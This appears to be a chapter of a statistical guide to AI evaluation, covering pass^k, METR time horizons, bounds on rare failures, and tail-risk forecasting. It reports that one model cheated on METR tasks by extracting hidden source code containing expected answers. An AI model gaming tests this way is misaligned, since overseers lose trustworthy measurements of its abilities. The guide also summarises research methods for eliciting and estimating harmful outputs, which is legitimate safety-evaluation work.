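System A is better for someone who can recognise a correct answer and retry until the system produces one. System B is better for a company that needs the same routine job done every day, provided it first finds out which jobs the system can do. For eight *different* tasks drawn at random from the pool, both systems have the same chance of completing all eight, 0.8^8 or 17%. So pass^8 doesn't predict how often a system will complete a varied day's work without a failure.

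Real systems fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same success probability, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

An evaluator can estimate these measures from repeated attempts at a task by counting subsets of the attempts. Among all possible sets of k attempts, the share containing only successes is an unbiased estimate of p^k, and the share containing at least one success is an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, 10 attempts form 45 possible pairs. If 3 of the attempts succeeded, 3 pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%. Twenty-four pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%.

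Plugging 0.3 into the formulas gives 9% and 51% instead. This plug-in method overestimates pass^k on average because p^k curves upwards, so overestimating p raises the result more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. If p is 0.3, plug-in estimates of pass^2 from ten attempts average 11.1%, compared with the true value of 9%. The method underestimates pass@k on average.

Counting subsets works only when the evaluator has at least k attempts, and the plug-in method becomes very unreliable when k is much larger than m. A task with p = 0.95 produces five successes in five attempts 77% of the time. In those cases, the plug-in estimate of pass^60 is 100%, but the true value is less than 5%.

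### Estimating long runs from five attempts

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, address this problem by estimating how success probabilities are distributed across all the tasks in a benchmark, a form of hierarchical model. They assume that each task's success probability comes from a mixture of one to four beta distributions. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most probable, and use the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, to decide how many beta distributions to include. With a single Beta(a, b), the estimate is

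pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

For example, Beta(0.8, 0.2) has a mean of 80%, like Systems A and B, and gives a pass^8 of 56%. A similar product gives pass@k, and the same fit works for any k, even one larger than the number of attempts.

To test the method, the researchers used existing results with 80 attempts at every task. The data cover 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, all of them in competition mathematics or graduate-level questions. They fitted the model to a random five attempts per task and compared its estimates with those from all 80. The average errors at k = 60, in percentage points, were:

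| Data | Tasks per benchmark | pass^60, plug-in | pass^60, beta mixture | pass@60, plug-in | pass@60, beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 20 models | 30 | 17.0 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics, 4 model settings | 30 to 53 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The large benchmark probably has the smallest errors because the method's estimate of the distribution depends as much on the number of tasks as on the number of attempts at each, though the models and the difficulty also differ. With 30 to 53 tasks, the average error for pass^60 is ten points, which is large.

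When the evaluator already has at least k attempts per task, counting subsets is more accurate than the beta mixture on all three collections. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for longer runs and for calculating intervals.

On one benchmark of 30 mathematics problems, the method's 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average. The intervals allow for how results might change with a different 30 problems, while the 80-attempt value comes from the same 30, so it should fall inside more than 95% of the time. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the intervals than a test on new problems would be.

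The criterion chose a single beta distribution rather than a mixture in 95% of all fits, and five attempts per task cannot identify more than two components. The estimate of pass^60 therefore depends heavily on the beta shape being right for probabilities close to 1, where five attempts provide little information. A task that an agent completes with probability 0.99 and one it never fails both usually produce five successes out of five, but the chance of 60 successes in a row is 55% for the first and 100% for the second. The beta shape worked well on these benchmarks, but the study did not test it on tasks where an agent uses tools for hours. Attempts that share a faulty server would also violate the model's assumption that attempts are independent.

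### A curve that depends on a few hard tasks

METR's time horizons are an example of a measure with large between-task error in the range of most interest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. People can easily misread it as how long a model can work alone. One of its main creators wrote in a January 2026 METR post that many people also overstate its precision.

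METR gives each model a suite of software tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with several attempts at each. It then fits a logistic curve,

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the h and β that make the results most probable, and it reduces the weight of tasks from large families of similar tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes.

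Because the curve is so shallow, small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, and β stayed at 0.6, the horizon would be almost 24 hours.

The curve also does not show the difference between Systems A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

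METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families makes the interval reflect variation between tasks, which resampling only the attempts would miss. But the bootstrap can only reuse tasks METR has, so it cannot show how a model would do on longer tasks.

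In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old suite. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the others. *How to game the METR plot* criticized the earlier data for having only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models lay.

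The larger suite soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it estimated the model's horizon to be "at least 16 hours". METR warns on the tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of curve.

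Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on early models.

METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Errors in the human times could also have inflated the estimate, since the longest recorded times are likely to include some overestimates. METR's rough correction for this lowered the horizon by 25% to 40%.

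In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and without them the curve could drop more steeply on longer tasks.

METR also checked which curves best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Most of the other curves gave estimates within METR's published intervals, and according to the analysis, the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The intervals are therefore more informative than the headline estimates, although they don't explicitly account for errors in the human times.

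Longer tasks would reduce this problem, but they create others. In June 2026, METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In September, METR tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Five demanding tasks can reveal a lot about a model, but their average score would have a large between-task error.

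METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. On one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A horizon based mainly on automatically scored software tasks would not have predicted that result, however many times METR had run each task.

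## Rare events and zero observed failures

A system with a 1% chance of failing on each use has a 37% chance of passing 100 safety tests in a row, and it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. If it did pass all 100, the plug-in forecast would be that it never fails, and the Wald interval would run from 0% to 0%.

### The rule of three

Let p now be the probability of failure on one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

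(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 tests with no failures, the bound is 3%, or 2.95% without the approximation. One failure in the 100 tests would raise it to about 4.7%.

This bound is slightly lower than the 3.6% upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

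A failure rate of 3% would produce 30,000 failures in a million uses. The clean record is also compatible with no failures at all, so it gives someone planning a large deployment little idea of how many failures to expect. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials, which would cost $30 million at $10 a run, the average for AISI's shorter cyber tasks. Even a system that fails once in a million uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next million.

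In practice the bound is often higher than 3/n, because someone also has to notice the failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) calculated the bound for an audit at OpenAI of about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. They assumed that the audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20, which makes the lowest rate the audit could reliably detect 20/700,000, or about 0.003%. The rule of three would have given a rate about seven times lower.

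Their study also tested four successive GPT-5-series models on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The graders found no unsafe extremist content in the responses from any of the four models. In production, the same models produced such content at rates between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. A small test would rarely detect rates that low, and the repeated zeros did not reveal that the rate had risen more than fivefold between the last two models.

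### How much the prior matters

Zero failures in 100 tests is strong evidence against a failure rate of 10%, but it barely distinguishes a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, because either would produce no failures at least 99% of the time. For failure rates below about one in a thousand, the posterior therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

| Prior on the failure rate | Mean after 0 failures in 100 | 95% upper bound | Expected failures in a million uses |
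|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 2.9% | 9,804 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.50% | 1.9% | 4,950 |
| Rate near 1 in 10,000, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.0099% | 0.030% | 99 |
| Half on "never fails", half uniform | 0.0096% | 0% | 96 |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same upper bound as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives about half as many expected failures as the uniform prior. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior to replace zero counts with small positive rates, because a forecast of exactly zero would imply that even one failure in production is impossible.

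The third prior might come from someone who has watched similar systems fail about once in 10,000 uses. Before the tests, this person expected 100 failures in a million uses. Afterwards they expect 99, so the tests barely changed the estimate.

The average number of failures is almost the same under the last two priors, but the chance of getting through a million uses without any failure is 1% under the third and 99% under the fourth. The fourth gives 99% because the clean record has raised the probability that the system never fails from 50% to 99%, and the remaining 1% includes some very high failure rates. The 100 tests cannot show which of the two priors describes the system. A company that could survive 100 failures but not 10,000 might prefer the third case, while one that could not survive a single failure would prefer the fourth.

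### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear protection systems met this problem before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that some systems need to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could not give enough confidence in them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call such requirements "ultra-high reliability". To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy.

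Running many copies at once shortens testing time but doesn't reduce the total amount of testing needed. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that amount for automated cars in a RAND Corporation study. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Showing that they are 20% safer, with some deaths during testing, would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

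These calculations leave out everything the engineers know apart from the road tests. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, and the previous table shows how much the result depends on the prior's shape when there are no failures. An assessor may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target" without grounds for choosing a particular distribution.

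Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the statement that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with it, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim in question. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a target ε, and wants to claim that it is below a less demanding bound p. After n clean trials, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The first choice is as pessimistic as the assessor's statement allows. The second makes an unsafe system as hard as possible to catch, because a system that failed much more often would probably have failed during the tests. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the rate is below p is then

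θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For 95% confidence, the number of clean trials has to be about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to automated cars with a target death rate one hundredth of the human rate. To claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the design meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

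The same formula applies to 100 clean tests of an AI system. If an assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the system fails at most once in a thousand uses, the tests support at least 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%. An assessor who was 10% confident beforehand can claim only 68% confidence in that bound. Neither assessor can support a bound below one in a thousand, however many clean tests they run, because their stated beliefs give no reason to favour a lower rate.

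The difficulty with this method is justifying θ. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also observe that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance. There is little basis for a θ of 90% for a language model without a simple, separately verified safeguard.

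Conservative Bayesian inference requires far more testing when failures occur. With 43 deaths, about the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles, it requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. Updating the system also adds to the testing required. Suppose one version of a car has driven the necessary 69 million miles and the company then updates it. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. AI developers update their models often, and few could say with 99% confidence that an update has made no kind of failure more common.

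Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the question. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound on the failure rate differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic.

One response is to gather some of the evidence after release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited period. Safe operation during that period then supports a longer or larger deployment. This limits the harm from an early mistake, but the first stage still exposes people to a system whose failure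 rate nobody has established.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Even when a test does turn up failures, the evaluator may want to know how many others it missed. Good, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published in 1953, studied the equivalent problem for animals. A naturalist catches N animals at random and finds that n₁ species appear exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet caught is about

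n₁/N.

Good gave Alan Turing a very large part of the credit, because Turing had suggested the underlying formula to him several years earlier.

The estimate needs almost no assumptions about how common the species are. Let species i make up a share p_i of the population. It escapes a sample of N animals with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected share of the population that belongs to unseen species is

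Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^N.

In a sample of N + 1 animals, species i appears exactly once with probability (N + 1)p_i(1 − p_i)^N. The expected number of species seen once is therefore N + 1 times the unseen share. Replacing that expected number with the observed n₁, and N + 1 with N, gives Good's estimate, n₁/N.

Suppose an evaluator runs a system 1,000 times on randomly chosen tasks and records 50 failures. Five kinds of failure occur 20, 12, 7, 4 and 2 times, and five other kinds occur once each. The chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the next run fails, the chance that the failure is of a new kind is about 5/50, or 10%. If the system then runs a million times on the same mix of tasks, about 5,000 runs will end in kinds of failure that did not appear in the test. A developer who fixed all ten known kinds, without introducing others, would reduce the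 failure rate from about 5% to 0.5%.

Good also corrects the estimates for species that the naturalist did catch. If n_r species appear r times each, the share of the population belonging to any one of them is about r\*/N, where

r\* = (r + 1)n_(r+1)/n_r.

In the example, only one kind of failure occurred twice, so each kind seen once gets a count of 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 instead of 1. A kind of failure seen once in a test usually appeared partly by luck, so its true rate is likely to be lower than the observed one. But the 0.4 is too noisy to rely on because it depends on the single kind seen twice. Good advises smoothing the sequence n₁, n₂, n₃, … before using the formula, and states that the results become more applicable as n₁ grows. Even the estimate of 0.5% is rough, since n₁ has a standard deviation of about √5, or 2.2.

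The formula doesn't help after 100 tests without a failure. Every run then belongs to the same kind, "no failure", so n₁ is zero and the estimated chance of something new is also zero, which repeats the plug-in mistake.

Good assumes a random sample from one very large population, and AI tests often violate this. If an evaluator runs the same ten tasks 100 times each, a failure on one run of a task will tend to recur on other runs. Few kinds of failure will appear only once, so the estimate will be too low for other tasks. Testers who search for failures are not sampling at random, so their n₁/N applies to their search, not to ordinary use. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator classifies failures. Treating all invented citations as one kind of failure gives a lower n₁ than sorting them by subject.

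### Extrapolating from the worst queries

If a test records only whether each response was harmful, two harmless responses look the same even when one query had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful response and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest values in a small test can then indicate what to expect from a larger number of queries, even if no response in the test was harmful.

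Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. In a test with 1,000 queries, the evaluator can estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000) but has no data on Q(100,000). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how the upper tail of many distributions behaves. Jones and colleagues assume a case in which −ln Q(n) falls in proportion to a power of n, so its plot against n on logarithmic scales is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

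For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3.2, or 0.06%. The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3.2, which is a factor of 0.8. If it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 2.56 for one query in 10,000 and 2.05 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have roughly a 0.9% chance of producing the behaviour each time someone sent it.

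The forecast can answer several questions about a deployment. A developer may want to know the elicitation probability of the worst query, or the share of queries above some threshold. The chance of at least one harmful response among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n),

where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. This can be close to 1 even when every individual probability is small.

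Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on sets of 10,000 or more. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities in the test instead of only the highest.

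| Forecast | Average error, extrapolating the highest values | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The researchers reported errors on a logarithmic scale, which are converted to factors here. Extrapolating the highest values was much more accurate than the baseline, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72%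 for the baseline, so it erred on the side of caution more often.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could do so without generating thousands of responses. The same information can be worded in many other ways, so this method understates the risk. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

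The most important assumption is that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* drew both from one pool, so it tested whether the method works for more queries but not for different ones. Real attackers change their queries in response to what works. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times as large as the test, or a few thousand times for the chance of at least one harmful response, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries. The straight line may continue that far, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

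Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced the shortcut with estimates for whole responses. They first showed that checking one response per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable response to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

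Sampling 10,000 responses to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful response a weight equal to

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

To estimate how often the original model would respond harmfully, the evaluator averages the weights, counting harmless responses as zero. Suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully 20% of the time, and each harmful response is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, giving it a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The evaluator would see about 100 harmful responses in 500 samples from the unsafe version, but probably none in 500 samples from the original model.

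On the requests that Angell and colleagues tested, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling and needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and depends on an automated judge to decide which responses are harmful.

The researchers also had another model paraphrase each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to the next user who asks for the same thing. The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. This was an easy test, because a random split leaves versions of nearly every request in both parts, and the second part was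 little more than twice the size of the first.

### Rare successes

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same problem when a system never succeeds. The first version of Mythos Preview failed every attempt at Cooling Tower. Knowing whether its probability of success was 1% or one in a million would have given evaluators a better idea of how close it was to succeeding.

Phuong and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, proposed several ways to estimate such probabilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The simplest divides a task into milestones that the system has to reach in order. The evaluator starts some runs from each milestone and multiplies the success rates:

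P(task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × …

Suppose a task has two milestones and the system has a 1/20 chance of reaching each, so it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 complete runs, there is a 78% chance of seeing no successes. Running 100 attempts at each milestone instead, and multiplying the two success rates, reduces the chance of a zero estimate to about 1% and the standard error from 0.5 percentage points to 0.16. The total work is similar because each attempt covers only part of the task.

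Other researchers later tested the method on ten agent tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, and ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if it reached every milestone in order, the milestone estimates agreed with the complete runs on nine tasks. When they counted any run with the correct final answer as successful, the estimates were usually too low, and the 97.5% intervals for seven tasks did not contain the observed success rate.

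The estimates were too low because the multiplication counts only the planned route, and the system could succeed without following it. It could do steps in a different order, guess the result of a step it had failed, or solve a problem in a way the evaluator had not foreseen. For a dangerous capability, this error understates the risk, and it is likely to grow as systems get better at finding their own solutions.

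The estimate also depends on the starting point for later milestones. On one task, only seven of 100 attempts reached the first milestone, all with poor work that made the next step harder. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead raised the estimated success rate for the whole task to 4.3%, while the system's actual rate was 1%.

If a system could not reach a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues brought in an expert. In their "expert best-of-N" method, the system proposes N possible actions at each step, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability that the model gave them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by

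1/[i(i + 1)].

These factors add up to 1 over all positions, so they form a valid probability distribution, but the choice of distribution is arbitrary. Even when the expert always accepts the system's first proposal, each step halves the estimate. A system that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success probability of 1/1,024. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing a word on the screen, would halve it again. The number does not estimate how often the system would succeed alone. It may still be useful as a record of how much help the system needed, though another expert might have chosen differently.

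As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular human-written solution. This is a lower bound on the model's probability of success, and it is often far too low because most tasks have a vast number of solutions. The researchers who tested the milestone method concluded that only complete runs were reliable enough for critical decisions.

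Multiplying probabilities works better when every route to the final event passes through the earlier stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) ensure this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by defining the stages as thresholds on a score instead of steps in a plan. One behaviour they study is generating extremely long responses. A response longer than 10,000 tokens is also longer than 5,000 and 2,000 tokens, so the chance of exceeding 10,000 is exactly the product of the conditional chances at each threshold.

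The method begins with random prompts and keeps those whose responses exceed a length threshold, set for instance to keep the top tenth. It then makes small random changes to these prompts to create a new set, rejecting any change that brings the response below the threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. If two rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the final set produce responses over the target length, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

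This approach needs a score that rises steadily as responses get closer to the event. Response length is such a score, but many dangerous tasks lack one. The probability also refers to prompts that the method generates, which are strings of tokens produced by a random process based on another language model and do not resemble what users type. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

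## Bias from selecting the best score and from incomplete elicitation

Developers usually test more than one version of a system. Arawjo describes an engineer who compares 12 configurations before deployment and needs to know whether the highest scorer is stable enough to ship. Suppose all 12 have a true success rate of 70% and the engineer gives each one 20 trials. Each score is an unbiased estimate of that rate, but the highest of the 12 averages 86%. If the engineer retests the top scorer without changing it, its score will fall by 16 points on average.

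### The best of twelve

The best score is k or lower only if all twelve scores are. If F(k) is the binomial probability that one configuration gets k or fewer successes, the expected best result is

Σ (k = 0 to 19) [1 − F(k)^12] = 17.15 successes out of 20.

The excess grows with the number of configurations, though more and more slowly:

| Configurations tried | Expected best score | Expected fall on a fresh test |
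|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 points |
| 2 | 76% | 6 points |
| 5 | 82% | 12 points |
| 12 | 86% | 16 points |
| 50 | 91% | 21 points |

The fall is an example of regression to the mean, which also makes low scores tend to rise on a retest. The worst of the twelve configurations scores 53% on average and would gain 17 points on a fresh test. An engineer who rewrote that configuration's prompt before retesting it would probably credit the new prompt for the gain.

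More trials help, but slowly. With 200 trials per configuration, the winner would still lose about 5 points.

Selection affects the winner's confidence interval less than its score, because intervals from 20 trials are wide. The winner's 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate of 70% about 91% of the time with twelve configurations, but only 46% with a hundred.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option on average turns out worse than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased.

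Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the truly best option b. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than c's. Since the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left cannot be negative.

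If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With twelve it is 1.63, which would be 16.7 points in the engineer's case. The exact figure is slightly lower, 15.8 points, because a score cannot exceed 100%.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the highest scorer is then more likely to be the best. With three options, the disappointment is 0.85 standard errors if they are equally good, 0.54 if they are spaced one standard error apart, and 0.07 if they are spaced three apart. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

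Shared errors also reduce the bias from selecting the best score. If all twelve configurations attempt the same 20 tasks and the tasks happen to be easy, all the scores will be too high, but choosing the highest adds less error than it would if each configuration had its own tasks.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of trials and measure it on another. The engineer has already run 240 trials, so running 20 more for the winner adds little work, and they give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 10 points. The estimate stays unbiased only if the engineer reports it regardless of the result. If the engineer tests the runner-up after a disappointing result, the fresh trials become another round of selection.

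Shrinkage, or partial pooling, needs no new trials. Here it keeps only a fraction w of each score's difference from the group mean:

w = (variance of the true rates) / (variance of the true rates + chance variance of a score).

Suppose the twelve configurations get 17, 16, 16, 15, 15, 14, 14, 13, 13, 12, 12 and 11 successes. Their mean score is 70%, and the variance of the scores is 0.0086. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/20, or 0.0105. The scores therefore vary no more than scores from identical configurations would, so the estimated variance of the true rates is zero. That makes w zero, and the forecast for the winner is 70% instead of 85%.

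That answer is exactly right only because the configurations in this example are identical. If earlier projects had shown that such configurations differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, w would be 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0104), or 0.19, and the forecast would be 73%. The estimate of w is also noisy because it comes from only twelve scores. Somewhat less than half the time, the scores of identical configurations would vary more than expected from chance, and the forecast would then include part of the winner's lead even though that lead is due to luck.

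With equal numbers of trials, shrinkage does not change the ranking, so the engineer should still ship the configuration with 17 successes, other things being equal, but should not promise an 85% success rate.

The last remedy is to correct for the number of variants tried. The engineer could subtract the expected excess of 16 points, though this overcorrects if the configurations really differ. A Bonferroni correction instead divides the permitted error rate of 5% by twelve, which widens the winner's Wilson interval from 64%–95% to 53%–97%. Arawjo warns against applying this correction by habit to pairwise comparisons of systems tested on the same items, because those comparisons are strongly dependent.

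*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for selecting the best score that accounts for both real differences between models and the tasks they share. For SWE-bench Verified, the method repeatedly samples about 270 tasks with replacement from the 500 and re-ranks all 173 models on each sample. It measures how far the leader's score on each sample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark, then scales the average excess down because the samples are smaller than the benchmark. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, which the method estimates is 0.9 points too high.

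That is about half the standard error of a single score, and far less than it would be if the leading models were equally good and had independent errors. It still matters for claims of progress, because the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025 and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

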